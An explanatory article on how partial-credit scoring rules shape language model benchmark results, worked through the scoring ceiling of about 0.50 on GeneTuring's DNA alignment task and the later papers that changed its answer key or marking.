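# Partial credit in language model benchmarks: how scoring rules cap results and distort comparisons

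## How does a benchmark turn answers into a score, and where does partial credit come in?

Researchers compare language models by giving them a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Some benchmarks mark every answer as simply right or wrong. Others also give partial credit, often half the full mark, for an answer that is partly right or right but incomplete. Partial credit usually makes a benchmark more informative, but it can also distort the results. If no system can realistically earn the full mark, the scoring rule limits the score, and a reader who sees only the final number may mistake that limit for a limit of the models.

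### From one question to a published number

The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, a question with its reference answer. Together, the reference answers form the answer key. A grader (a program, a person or another language model) compares a system's response with the key, and a scoring rule turns that comparison into a number, usually between 0 and 1. Terms vary between fields. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for software teams, uses "task" for a single test and "trial" for each attempt at it, whereas papers on genomics benchmarks use "task" for a group of similar items.

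GeneTuring is a question-answering benchmark for genomics. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe a version with 16 groups of 100 questions, for which they marked 48,000 responses by hand. One group contains questions about which genes are related to a given disease. Suppose the answer key for an invented disease lists genes A, B and C, and a system answers A, B and D. The score in this group is the share of the key's genes that the response names, so this response gets 2/3, or 0.67.

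The mark is then averaged twice, first within its task and then across tasks. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GeneGPT*, tested a system that lets a language model query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. They used nine tasks from an earlier version of GeneTuring, with 50 items in each. A task score is the mean of its 50 marks, so the invented item would add about 0.013 to it. The macro-average is the unweighted mean of the task scores. The better of the two GeneGPT variants scored 0.84, 1.00, 1.00, 0.66, 0.98, 0.66, 1.00, 0.44 and 0.88 on the nine tasks. These scores add up to 7.46, and dividing by nine gives 0.83, the figure in the paper's abstract.

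Those nine scores measure different things. Some are percentages of exactly right answers, one is an average share of genes found, and one (the 0.44) includes half marks. *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) still averages scores produced under these same rules. Each task counts for one ninth of the macro-average, so a task that stays at 0.44 lowers it by about 0.06 compared with a full score, whether the system or the scoring rule is responsible for the lost marks.

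### The standard scoring rules

Exact match scores a response 1 if it equals the key and 0 otherwise. Graders normally tidy the text first. *BOS Summary* (2026), for instance, converts both the response and the key to lower case and strips punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Most other rules count overlap. Recall is the share of the key that appears in the response, and precision is the share of the response that appears in the key. For the response A, B, D both are 2/3. The F1 score combines them as

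F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which here is again 0.67. In token-overlap F1 the units are tokens, roughly words; in the example each gene name is one token. The Jaccard index divides the number of elements that the two sets share by the number of different elements in both sets together. The key and the response share two genes (A and B) and contain four between them (A, B, C and D), so the index is 0.50.

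A half-mark rule is cruder because it gives 0.5 to any response that meets some condition for being partly right, however much is missing. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with its own points. A hypothetical rubric for the gene item might give 0.3 for each correct gene and 0.1 for naming no wrong gene, so the response A, B, D would score 0.6.

The rules differ most in how they treat added wrong answers, as two more responses to the same item show. One leaves out the wrong gene, and the other names all three correct genes plus the wrong one.

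| Scoring rule | A, B | A, B, D | A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Token-overlap F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Half mark for any correct gene | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Invented rubric | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Recall, but zero after any error | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Recall does not penalize wrong additions, so a system that listed every human gene would score 1.00. The rule in the last row is the opposite extreme. It comes from *SPM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on scanning probe microscopy, and gives proportional credit for an incomplete selection of options but no credit if the selection includes a wrong one.

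Rubrics can also subtract points for errors. For some of its dimensions, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses a factor of 1 for a criterion that the response meets, 0.5 for one it partly meets, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it earned 2.5 of 7 points, or 35.71 out of 100. A response that met two criteria, partly met one and omitted four would have earned the same score.

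In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) add conditions to a weighted sum of criteria. Failing a "blocker", an essential requirement, caps the score below the full mark, for example at 0.60. Failing a "gate", such as the requirement to leave the project's own tests untouched, sets the score to zero. This cap is deliberate, and the team checks before release that a reference solution to each task scores 1.0.

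### Why benchmark makers adopted partial credit

The historical precedent is SQuAD, a reading test with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a stretch of text from the passage. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reported both exact match and token-overlap F1, taking the best F1 over several reference answers to each question. They also measured human performance by scoring one crowdworker's answer against the other workers' answers. On the test set, people scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1.

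Most of the mismatches came from inessential words. One worker might select "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the key, exact match scores the shorter one 0. Without the article, the key has four words and the response has two of them, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Models still lose marks for harmless differences of form. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) gives the example of a model that works out a dividend correctly and writes "19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million) where the key has "Rs. 19,000 crore". A strict string comparison gives it zero. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the grading, ambiguous instructions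 and a restrictive set-up around the model, so the 53-point gain does not measure the effect of rigid marking alone.

The other reason for partial credit is that all-or-nothing marking discards information. Anthropic advises teams to "build in partial credit" for tasks with several components. In its example, a customer support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund does better than one that fails at the first step.

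Pass/fail marking can lose a lot of information on very hard tasks. In the software benchmark of Vrdoljak and colleagues, four of the seven models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so pass/fail scores would have put all four within about three points of each other. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 40.0%, was clearly ahead. The other three remained statistically indistinguishable.

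Partial credit can also help diagnose errors. *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial skill, includes questions with several correct options. When it gave half credit for selecting only some of them, every model's score was clearly higher than under exact match. Incomplete selections therefore made up a good part of what exact match had counted as failure.

These two reasons call for different remedies. An answer that has the right content in other words is fully correct, and a better grader would give it full marks, whereas an answer that does only part of the job should get an intermediate mark. Token-overlap F1 treats both the same way because it counts words. That was a reasonable compromise for short extracts from a passage, where few variations are possible, but a reader can't tell from the score whether different wording or a partly correct answer lowered it.

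### Four situations behind a half mark

A mark of 0.5 means the response partly agrees with the key. The disagreement can come from the question, the response or the key.

An underspecified question leaves out information needed to determine a single right answer. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a question in the Natural Questions benchmark that does not specify the championship, the measure of wealth or the year. A system can choose a sensible reading, answer it precisely and still fail to match the answer key. Jin and colleagues had this problem in mind when they gave half marks for the right chromosome with the wrong position in GeneTuring's DNA alignment task, whose questions do not specify a reference genome.

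Underspecified questions seem to be common. A language model used as a classifier labelled 15.9% of sampled questions from the quiz benchmark TriviaQA as underspecified, and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, a benchmark of multi-step questions. These are rough estimates, because the classifier's labels matched expert labels only 77% of the time. Huang and colleagues then had a model rewrite the flagged questions, and GPT-4o's F1 score on the benchmark HotpotQA rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. The rewriting model had access to the reference answers, so this 17-point increase is an upper bound on the gain from clearer questions.

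An underspecified answer is a true response to a clear question, but it is less precise than the answer key. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses the example of when Barack Obama was born, for which "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct. Exact match against the full date gives "1961" a score of zero. Token-overlap F1 gives it 0.50, since it contains one of the key's three tokens and no others. The same formula gives 0.67 to the false answer "August 4, 1962".

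These two situations are sometimes hard to tell apart. Huang and colleagues count an unstated level of detail as one way a question can be underspecified, and by that standard "when" might be incomplete if it does not ask for a day. A useful test is whether a more precise answer would have matched the key. Someone who answers "1961" could have matched it by adding the day and month, but no amount of added detail would help someone who names the richest club of a different championship.

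The answer key may also be wrong or out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still gives China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the keys of five well-known benchmarks with facts retrieved from the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change over time, between 24% and 64% of the keys' answers were out of date. The retrieved facts were correct in about nine of ten cases that people checked.

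Errors of this sort tend to persist. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found that new benchmarks often copy items from old ones, including their mistakes, and that some items have no single defensible answer. A correct response to a faulty item scores zero under all-or-nothing marking, but partial credit makes the fault harder to notice. If a key lists three genes and researchers have since withdrawn one, a system that returns the two valid genes gets a recall of 0.67 and appears to have missed one.

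Finally, a response may be partly right and partly wrong. Vietnam's national school-leaving examination has questions made up of four true/false statements. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ministry awards 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points for zero to four correct judgements. A candidate with three right thus receives 0.50, where proportional marking would give 0.75. The candidate loses the other half point because of a real mistake, but the ministry chose the size of the deduction. Under this rule, six correct judgements out of eight earn 1.00 point if they are split three and three over two questions, but 1.25 if they are split four and two.

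So the same 0.5 can call for a clearer question, a key that accepts several levels of detail, a corrected key, or no repair at all. Averaging the marks makes the cause harder still to recover. Let *f* be the share of items with the full mark and *h* the share with a half mark, and let all the others score zero. The mean is then

mean = *f* + *h*/2.

The mean score alone doesn't determine both the share of answers that got full credit (*f*) and the share that got half credit (*h*). A mean of 0.45 is compatible with *f* = 0.45 and *h* = 0, with *f* = 0.30 and *h* = 0.30, or with *f* = 0 and *h* = 0.90.

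Summarising the same marks differently can separate these cases. Shang and colleagues report as "accuracy" the share of answers that earned 1 or 0.5, so a system with 45 full marks in 100 items has an accuracy of 45%, and a system with 90 half marks has 90%. They also report an overall score that counts each wholly wrong answer as −1, to penalise confident errors. If both systems attempt every item, the first scores −0.10 and the second 0.35.

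Two systems can have the same mean score of 0.45 when one earns full marks on 45% of its answers and the other earns half marks on 90%, with zero for the rest. If half marks are the most the second system can earn on any item, its highest possible mean is 0.50, and it falls 0.05 short of that.

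## Why did every system stall below one half on GeneTuring's DNA alignment task?

In GeneTuring's DNA alignment task, systems must find where a piece of DNA lies in the human genome. Several systems have come close to earning half marks on nine answers in ten and full marks on none. They usually named the right chromosome, yet most scored between 0.44 and 0.48. The score hardly rose when researchers changed the language model, the prompt or the design of the surrounding software. This plateau arises because the answer key and the systems' search tool number the same DNA differently, and the scoring rule gives half a mark when the numbers disagree.

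### What the task asks for

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion bases, written A, C, G and T, divided among chromosomes 1 to 22, X and Y. Aligning a short DNA sequence to the genome means finding where it occurs there. The result is a chromosome and the positions of the sequence's first and last bases, counted from one end of that chromosome.

GeneTuring's makers built each alignment item from its answer. Shang and colleagues report that the makers picked a chromosome at random, picked a starting position and a length of 100 to 150 bases, and copied the DNA at that location from a software package containing hg38, a version of the human genome. In the 2023 version of the task, the full location was the reference answer.

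A copy of the test file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, contains all 50 items of that version. Every question is "Align the DNA sequence to the human genome:" followed by a sequence. One item has a 102-base sequence that begins AGGCCCTCACCT. Its reference answer is chr7:71368450-71368551, which means bases 71,368,450 to 71,368,551 of chromosome 7.

The question does not specify which version of the genome those numbers refer to, or whether the chromosome alone would be enough. Jin and colleagues describe the task as mapping a sequence "to a specific human chromosome", although the answer key contains exact positions. GeneTuring's other location tasks are clearer. One is to name the chromosome on which a given SNP lies (a SNP is a place where people's DNA differs by a single letter), and the key contains only a chromosome, such as chr11.

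### Why the same DNA has several positions

A genome assembly is a published version of a reference genome. Sequencing machines read DNA in fragments, and researchers join the fragments into chromosomes, leaving gaps where they cannot work out the order. Later assemblies fill gaps and correct mistakes, and each base they add or remove shifts the position number of every later base on that chromosome. The two assemblies that matter most here are GRCh37, from 2009, and GRCh38, from 2013, which is also called hg38. CHM13, a more recent sequence from a single human cell line, has its own numbering.

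A database record that Jin and colleagues included in GeneGPT's prompt shows how large the shifts can be. It describes a SNP on chromosome 20 where some people have an A instead of a G. Its position is 50,298,395 in the current assembly and 48,914,932 in the previous one. These positions are almost 1.4 million bases apart, but they refer to the same base, and each is correct in its own assembly.

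GeneTuring's alignment questions are underspecified because the right position for a sequence differs from one assembly to another. The chromosome is nearly always the same in every assembly, so a question about it has one right answer.

### What the search tool returns

GeneGPT's language model writes a web request, a program sends it to the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), and the model reads the reply. For DNA sequences, the request goes to BLAST, a program that searches a database for the stretches most similar to a given sequence. One request submits the sequence, and a later one retrieves the matches, or hits.

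BLAST's result depends on the database it searches. The documentation and the worked example in GeneGPT's prompt both direct BLAST to NCBI's general nucleotide collection, which held about 93 million records with 1.1 trillion letters in total when Jin and colleagues prepared the example. Some records are whole chromosomes from various assemblies, and others are single genes or short fragments. BLAST reports a match's position within its record, counting from that record's first base.

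The worked example uses a 128-base sequence from chromosome 15, taken from the alignment task, and requests five hits. All five match the whole sequence exactly and have the same score, but their positions differ.

| Record | Position of the last matching base |
|---|---|
| Synthetic construct, chromosome 15 | 72,494,162 |
| A regulatory region on chromosome 15 (1,073 bases long) | 954 |
| CHM13, chromosome 15 | 89,712,685 |
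| Another nearly complete human chromosome 15 | 85,572,494 |
| The gene SLCO3A1 (315,834 bases long) | 315,834 at most |
| Answer key (hg38, chromosome 15) | 91,950,932 |

None of the hits gives the key's hg38 position, chr15:91950805-91950932. The title of the regulatory-region record mentions a location on the full chromosome, but that location refers to GRCh37 and is more than half a million bases away from the hg38 position. Four of the five titles name chromosome 15, so a careful reader can be confident about the chromosome. The same reader could also report chr15:89712558-89712685, which is exactly right for CHM13, but would need another source to find the key's answer.

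The worked example still ends with the key's answer, so it shows the model a conclusion that does not follow from the search results above it.

The example also strongly influences what the model does. When Jin and colleagues removed it from the prompt, performance on GeneTuring's two DNA alignment tasks fell significantly, whereas removing the written BLAST documentation had no such effect. A model that imitates the example will search the general collection and receive the same mixture of records.

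### The half-mark rule and GeneGPT's 0.44

Jin and colleagues saw part of the problem. They gave half a mark for the right chromosome with a wrong position, to allow for the missing assembly. An exact match with the key earned 1, and any other answer earned 0. This was more lenient than strict exact matching, which would have given GeneGPT almost nothing.

In their example of a half-marked answer, the system gave chr8:1207812-1207946, while the key has chr8:7081648-7081782. The two ranges start almost 5.9 million bases apart, but both cover exactly 135 bases. A guess would be unlikely to have the right length, so the answer probably came from a full-length match in a record with different numbering. It might also have come from a second copy of the sequence elsewhere on the chromosome, since the human genome contains many repeats. The rule gives 0.5 both to a position that is correct in another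 assembly and to an invented position on the right chromosome.

Jin and colleagues tested two versions of GeneGPT's prompt: a full version with the documentation and four worked examples, and a slim version with only two examples, including the BLAST one. Both scored 0.44. Language models without access to sequence databases did far worse. GPT-3, ChatGPT and the new Bing scored 0.00, and the best of the others, BioGPT, reached 0.07. People marked these baselines by hand in the benchmark's original evaluation, so small differences between them and GeneGPT would mean little. But the gap between 0.07 and 0.44 is too large to be an accident of marking, so the task clearly distinguishes systems that can search for a sequence from those that can't.

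The score of 0.44 does not show how many chromosomes GeneGPT got right, but the paper's error analysis makes it possible to work this out. Jin and colleagues sorted GeneGPT's errors on the alignment task into 42 "other" errors and 7 cases in which the model misread the search results. They explain that the "other" class consists mostly of BLAST answers with the right chromosome and an unmatched range. These two classes account for 49 of the 50 items. If the "other" errors earned half marks, the misreadings earned nothing and the one remaining item earned the full mark, the score is

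(42 × 0.5 + 7 × 0 + 1)/50 = 22/50 = 0.44.

This breakdown is a reconstruction, not one that Jin and colleagues published, but it fits the published score exactly and leaves little room for alternatives. A score of 0.44 on 50 items means 22 points, and if one item earned 1 point, the other 21 points require 42 half marks. The error counts appear to describe the slim prompt. For example, they include 17 errors in the gene location task, which matches the slim version's score of 0.66 (33 of 50 correct) rather than the full version's 0.62. In this reconstruction, GeneGPT named the right chromosome for 43 of the 50 sequences.

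GeneGPT may have earned its single full mark by copying an answer from its prompt, in which case it earned none by searching. The first alignment question in the Hugging Face file also appears in the prompt's worked example, along with its answer. The error counts do not show which question earned the mark, so this is a guess. Later models with a worked BLAST example in their prompts earned no full marks, which suggests that models do not always copy such an answer.

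### The same plateau with other models

GeneGPT ran on Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025), in *Beyond GeneGPT*, therefore rebuilt the system with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their results are especially useful because the paper reports how many answers received full marks, half marks or zero.

An initial pilot used the first ten questions of each task. On alignment, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) scored 0.20, while Qwen2.5 (72 billion), a code-specialised version of Qwen2.5 (32 billion) and the original GeneGPT all scored exactly 0.50. A system would get that score by naming the right chromosome but the wrong position every time, although a mixture of full marks, half marks and zeros could also produce it. The code-specialised model matched GeneGPT on this task even though it averaged only 0.32 over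 all nine. It could write the requests but often failed to extract answers from the replies.

Chen and colleagues then improved the prompt and ran all 50 questions. The 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 each got 0 full marks, 45 half marks and 5 zeros. With a slim prompt, the larger model did slightly better and the smaller one did worse.

| System | Full marks | Half marks | Zeros | Score |
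|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneGPT, slim prompt (reconstructed) | 1 | 42 | 7 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, full prompt | 0 | 45 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, full prompt | 0 | 45 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, slim prompt | 0 | 39 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, slim prompt | 0 | 47 | 3 | 0.47 |

A later table in the same paper gives the 32-billion-parameter model a score of 0.09 with the slim prompt. This must be a misprint, because 39 half marks make 0.39, and only 0.39 is consistent with the model's published nine-task average of 0.467.

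Their next system, OpenBioLLM, divides the work among several agents, each a language model with a narrow job. Some agents plan the work and check the results, and others call the databases. A BLAST agent submits each sequence, waits for the results and tries again if they are not ready. The four versions, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, scored 0.46, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.48. Chen and colleagues examined the failures of the 0.46 version by hand and counted all 50 alignment items as errors. This version therefore earned no full marks, and its score came from naming the right chromosome on 46 items.

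These high counts cannot be luck, so the systems were finding the sequences. The most common chromosomes in the key each occur four times, so a program that always answered "chromosome 7" would get four half marks and a score of 0.04. When Shang and colleagues later marked only the chromosome, in a larger set of questions, the full version of GeneGPT got 91% right.

Chen and colleagues attribute the plateau to the difference between genome assemblies. The answer key uses hg38, while searches of NCBI's core nucleotide database often return positions from GRCh37 or from short cloned pieces of DNA. They add that the problem "affects any model in the GeneGPT pipeline". The five hits in GeneGPT's worked example support this explanation, since each is a perfect match at a position that differs from the key's.

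The paper's error analysis of OpenBioLLM is less convincing. It attributes 49 of the 50 alignment errors to insufficient information in the retrieved data, which it describes as a limit of the databases' quality and scope. This explanation fits the positions, because the searches often did not return hg38 coordinates, but it obscures that the system found the right chromosome 46 times. The paper also says that 17% of the alignment questions are unanswerable with NCBI's tools alone, which is inconsistent with attributing 49 of 50 errors to missing data.

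Other systems scored below the plateau. *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* lists two further variants of GeneGPT. One used GPT-3.5 and had scored 0.42, and the other used a different method of calling tools and had scored 0.06. When the researchers rebuilt them with GPT-4o-mini, they scored 0.07 and 0.31 respectively. The first variant's score fell mainly because the new model did not write its requests in the expected form, got stuck in a loop and returned no result. Scores below 0.50 can therefore still reveal real differences between systems, such as whether their tool calls work, because the plateau hides only what happens after the search succeeds.

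### The highest score within reach

The reachable maximum of a task is the highest score a system can earn under the scoring rule if it answers correctly using the method available to it. For the alignment task, that method is searching the general nucleotide collection.

The reachable maximum follows from two quantities. Let *u* be the share of items on which the system can earn at most a mark *w*, and suppose that it can earn the full mark on all the others. The best possible score is then

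(1 − *u*) × 1 + *u* × *w* = 1 − (1 − *w*)*u*.

If the search never returns the hg38 position, every item is affected, so *u* = 1. The rule gives *w* = 0.5, and the reachable maximum is 0.50. If GeneGPT could copy one answer from its prompt, *u* falls to 49/50 and the maximum rises to 0.51. Under strict exact matching, *w* would be 0, and so would the maximum. Half credit made the mismatch less damaging but harder to notice. Zeros for systems that had found almost every sequence would have looked suspicious, whereas 0.44 looks like a mediocre score on a hard task.

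The same formula gives the maximum for the macro-average over the nine GeneTuring tasks that Jin and colleagues used. A system can score at most 0.50 on one of the nine tasks, so *u* = 1/9 and the maximum is 8.5/9, or 0.944. This assumes that the other eight tasks allow full marks on every item, and any flawed items in them would lower the maximum. GeneGPT's average of 0.83 is 0.17 short of a full score, and about a third of that shortfall comes from the half of the alignment marks that it could not earn.

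GeneGPT's score of 0.44 is 0.56 below full marks. Of that gap, 0.50 lies above the reachable maximum. The other 0.06 is the 0.07 lost on the seven misread results, less the 0.01 gained from the one answer that earned full marks. Improving GeneGPT's language model could have added only those few hundredths, although the published score seemed to leave room to gain more than half the marks.

No system earned full marks by searching, so each system's score is half the share of sequences for which it named the right chromosome. This also halves the differences between systems. With the slim prompt, the smaller Qwen2.5 model named the right chromosome for 39 sequences (78%) and the larger one for 47 (94%). Their scores are 0.39 and 0.47, so a difference of 16 percentage points in accuracy becomes a difference of 0.08 in score.

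Giving half credit for a correct chromosome reduces the task's influence on the macro-average. Eight more correct answers in a task with ordinary marking would raise the average by 0.018, but eight more correct chromosomes raise it by only 0.009. Comparisons within the task are no less reliable, because half credit shrinks score differences and chance variation by the same factor. OpenBioLLM's four versions differ by at most two chromosomes out of 50, which is too little to rank them.

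### Whether the limit is artificial

Hong and Trejo Banos (2025), in *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)*, write that the 0.5 score "created an artificial performance ceiling" and misrepresented what the models could do, so they built a new answer key. Their description is partly right, but the half-mark rule does not by itself prevent a model from earning full marks.

The benchmark's sequences come from hg38, so a system that searches hg38 directly will find each one at the position in the key, unless the sequence occurs in more than one place. A system could also find a match in GRCh37 and convert its position to hg38 with standard software. Either method would earn full marks under the 2023 rule without any change to the questions.

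Another GeneTuring task shows that systems can retrieve hg38 sequences through NCBI. It reverses the alignment question by giving a location on a chromosome and asking for the DNA there. Shang and colleagues used the same regions as in the alignment task, told the systems to use NCBI's database and again did not name an assembly. SeqSnap, a version of GPT-4o that they had connected to NCBI's tools, returned the right sequence for all 100 items. The correct sequences come from hg38, so SeqSnap's lookups must have used that assembly, presumably by default, and leaving the assembly out of the question did not lower its score.

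The limit of 0.50 therefore comes from the question, the search tool and the scoring rule together. Searching hg38 would remove the limit, and so would giving a full mark for the right chromosome. Adding "hg38" to the question would not be enough while the search returned only records with other numbering. But because the question doesn't specify hg38, positions in other assemblies are also correct. If it did, a CHM13 position would be wrong, and it would be fair to deduct marks for it.

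The half mark can still be defended, because a position without an assembly is of little use to a geneticist, who would normally expect hg38 or want to know which assembly was used. Someone who looked up the CHM13 position from the worked example in an hg38 genome browser would land about 2.2 million bases from the right place. GeneGPT selected the database that caused this problem and its output included no warning, so as a complete product it arguably did only part of the job.

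This defence does not apply to the language models inside the product. Codex and the Qwen2.5 models followed the same worked example and received the same kind of search results, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a model could have found the hg38 position with a suitable tool. Researchers still use such scores to compare models. In those comparisons, 0.50 is a scoring ceiling, which is a highest reachable score that falls below the full score because of the scoring rule or the answer key, not because of the systems being compared. Hong and Trejo Banos are right to call it artificial in this sense.

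The published half marks show that the systems found the right chromosomes, but some of the rejected positions may have been wrong in every assembly, especially for repetitive sequences. Checking this would require the stored responses and the database records behind them. Even a system that made no such mistakes would be limited to 0.50 if its search never returned hg38 positions.

### The age of the models

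All the systems that hit this ceiling used language models from 2022 to 2024: Codex (2022), a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini (all 2024). Hong and Trejo Banos tested models released as late as September 2025 but scored them only against their new answer key, so their results do not show how those models would do under the original rule.

No one appears to have reported running a 2026 model on the 2023 task with the half-mark rule, although such a run could be part of a larger evaluation. A stronger model would make fewer formatting and reading errors, which would bring it closer to 0.50. If it had to rely on the same search, it could score above 0.50 only by recalling or calculating hg38 positions. But an agent that can choose its own tools might recognise that the question omits the assembly, assume hg38 and search that genome directly, and then the ceiling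 would no longer apply.

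## What happened when later papers changed the answer key or the rule?

Between September 2025 and January 2026, three papers reported scores on the alignment task that were too high for a system earning only half marks. All three had changed the marking. Hong and Trejo Banos built a new answer key, *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* introduced a graded score for positions, and Shang and colleagues gave a full mark for the right chromosome. Chen and colleagues kept the 2023 rule in a paper from the same months, and none of their systems scored above 0.48 on the task. The new marking therefore seems to explain some of the improvement, but the systems, language models and questions also changed.

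### A new answer key

Hong and Trejo Banos wanted to know whether language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters could answer genomics questions if ordinary code handled most of the steps. In their system, Nano Bio-Agents, the model first identifies the type of question. A program looks up a fixed plan for that type and sends prewritten requests to NCBI's databases. The model otherwise only supplies details, such as a gene name or a DNA sequence, and reads the replies.

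Of 50 models tested on the nine GeneTuring tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, had the highest average, 98.26%. Thirty-two of the models exceeded 94.4%, the highest average possible with only half marks on the human alignment task. Claude 3.5 Haiku's nine task scores add up to 8.84, so it must have scored at least 0.84 on human alignment, even if it made no mistakes on the other eight tasks.

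GeneGPT's published average was 83%, about 15 points lower. The new alignment key can explain only part of this gap. GeneGPT scored 0.44 on one task out of nine, so raising that score to 1 would add

(1 − 0.44)/9 = 0.062

to its average, or about 6 points. Even this is generous, because it includes sequences for which GeneGPT probably named the wrong chromosome. If only the 43 right chromosomes in the reconstruction of its score had earned full marks, its average would have risen by less than 5 points.

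Hong and Trejo Banos also repaired other parts of the key. One question was about a gene identifier that does not exist in Ensembl, a public genome database. They added PTRH1 to the accepted answers for the official symbol of "PTH1". They excluded nine of the 450 questions (2%) because they could not reconcile the answers with the databases. These exclusions could have raised GeneGPT's average by at most 2 points, and only if it had failed all nine questions. The effect of the corrected answers is harder to bound because the paper does not report how many there were.

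The design of the system probably explains much of the rest. Qwen2.5 72B averaged 97.6% in Nano Bio-Agents but only 83.8% when Chen and colleagues used it in GeneGPT's design with an improved prompt. Alignment can account for at most 6 of the 14 points between these scores. In their pilot, Chen and colleagues traced some of Qwen2.5's errors to requests that left out the setting for sorting results by relevance, so the right gene could fall outside the five or ten results that the model received. A prewritten request can include this setting every time.

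It is less clear how the new key removed the ceiling on alignment. Hong and Trejo Banos write that they checked the coordinates against "a defined reference", but do not name it. If they used hg38, as the old key did, nearly all the answers should be unchanged, and the higher scores must come from a search that returns hg38 positions or from a more lenient comparison. If they used the numbering of whatever record their search returned, the key itself removed the ceiling, and a system that gave the correct hg38 position could now lose marks.

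They also ran a version in which code answers the questions through NCBI without a language model, to confirm that its answers matched the stored ones. This check is useful because it shows that a system can earn full marks with the available tools. But it also ties the answer key to the kind of database request that Nano Bio-Agents makes. If such a request returns a wrong position, the key may contain the same mistake, and the system would get full marks for it.

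Hong and Trejo Banos report that they applied the new key to every method they ran, including GeneGPT with a range of newer models. GeneGPT did well with large commercial models, but its scores fell and varied widely with smaller ones. On almost every question, Nano Bio-Agents did at least as well as GeneGPT with most models. This comparison is much more informative than the one with the published 83%, which the paper also uses to present its results. Hong and Trejo Banos acknowledge that it still favours Nano Bio-Agents somewhat, because they designed their system for small models and left GeneGPT's method unchanged.

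### A graded score for positions

*From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* presents GenomAgent, a multi-agent system that can query more than one database at once. Besides NCBI, it uses the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) genome browser and a database of official gene names. One agent then combines the replies into an answer.

GenomAgent scored 0.85 on sequence alignment, and the slim version of GeneGPT scored 0.66. Each figure is the average of two tasks, human alignment and naming the species a sequence comes from. A system with only half marks on human alignment could average at most (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. To average 0.85, GenomAgent must have scored at least about 0.70 on human alignment, even if it named every species correctly. Under the 2023 rule, a score of 0.70 would require at least 20 exact positions out of 50.

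But GenomAgent's developers changed the 2023 rule to an "enhanced partial scoring" that calculates the similarity of both the start and the end position to the key. The paper gives no formula, and the choice matters a great deal. In the worked example from GeneGPT's prompt, the key has chr15:91950805-91950932, while the same sequence lies at chr15:89712558-89712685 in the CHM13 assembly. A rule could give 0.5 for the right chromosome and up to 0.5 more for the similarity of the positions.

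If similarity is one minus the relative difference between the two numbers, the CHM13 start position has a similarity of

1 − 2,238,247/91,950,805 = 0.976,

and the end position has the same value to three decimals. The answer then earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.976 = 0.99. If similarity is instead the share of digits that agree, place by place, it is zero for both positions, and the answer earns 0.50. These two formulas are only illustrations, but they show that "similarity" could mean almost full marks for a position in another assembly or no extra credit at all.

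Numerical closeness is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. The relative-difference formula would give more credit to an invented position one million bases from the key than to the CHM13 position, which is correct in its own assembly but 2.2 million bases from the key.

GenomAgent's access to UCSC could also explain its score. UCSC's browser can search a chosen assembly for a sequence, and an exact hg38 position found this way would earn a full mark even under the 2023 rule. The developers don't report how many exact positions GenomAgent found or which database supplied them, so its score could reflect better searching, more lenient marking or both.

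To separate these effects, let *x* be the score that GeneGPT's answers would earn under the new rule. The published difference is then

0.85 − 0.66 = (0.85 − *x*) + (*x* − 0.66).

The first bracket compares the two systems under the same rule, and the second is the effect of the rule change on GeneGPT's score. If the new rule gives no extra credit for positions in other assemblies, *x* is about 0.66 and the whole difference of 0.19 comes from the system. If the rule gives those positions nearly full marks, *x* could be as high as 0.87, and GenomAgent would have no lead.

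The developers write that they applied identical evaluation protocols to both systems, which would make *x* equal to 0.66. However, their GeneGPT figures appear to be copied from those that Jin and colleagues published in 2023. All four group averages and the overall average are the same for both the full and slim versions. The GenomAgent comparison also contains the same apparent error as the 2023 results. Both give the slim version an average of 0.84 for the two tasks on gene function, although its published scores of 0.66 and 1.00 average 0.83. The project page for *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* describes the comparison as one with "GeneGPT's main results".

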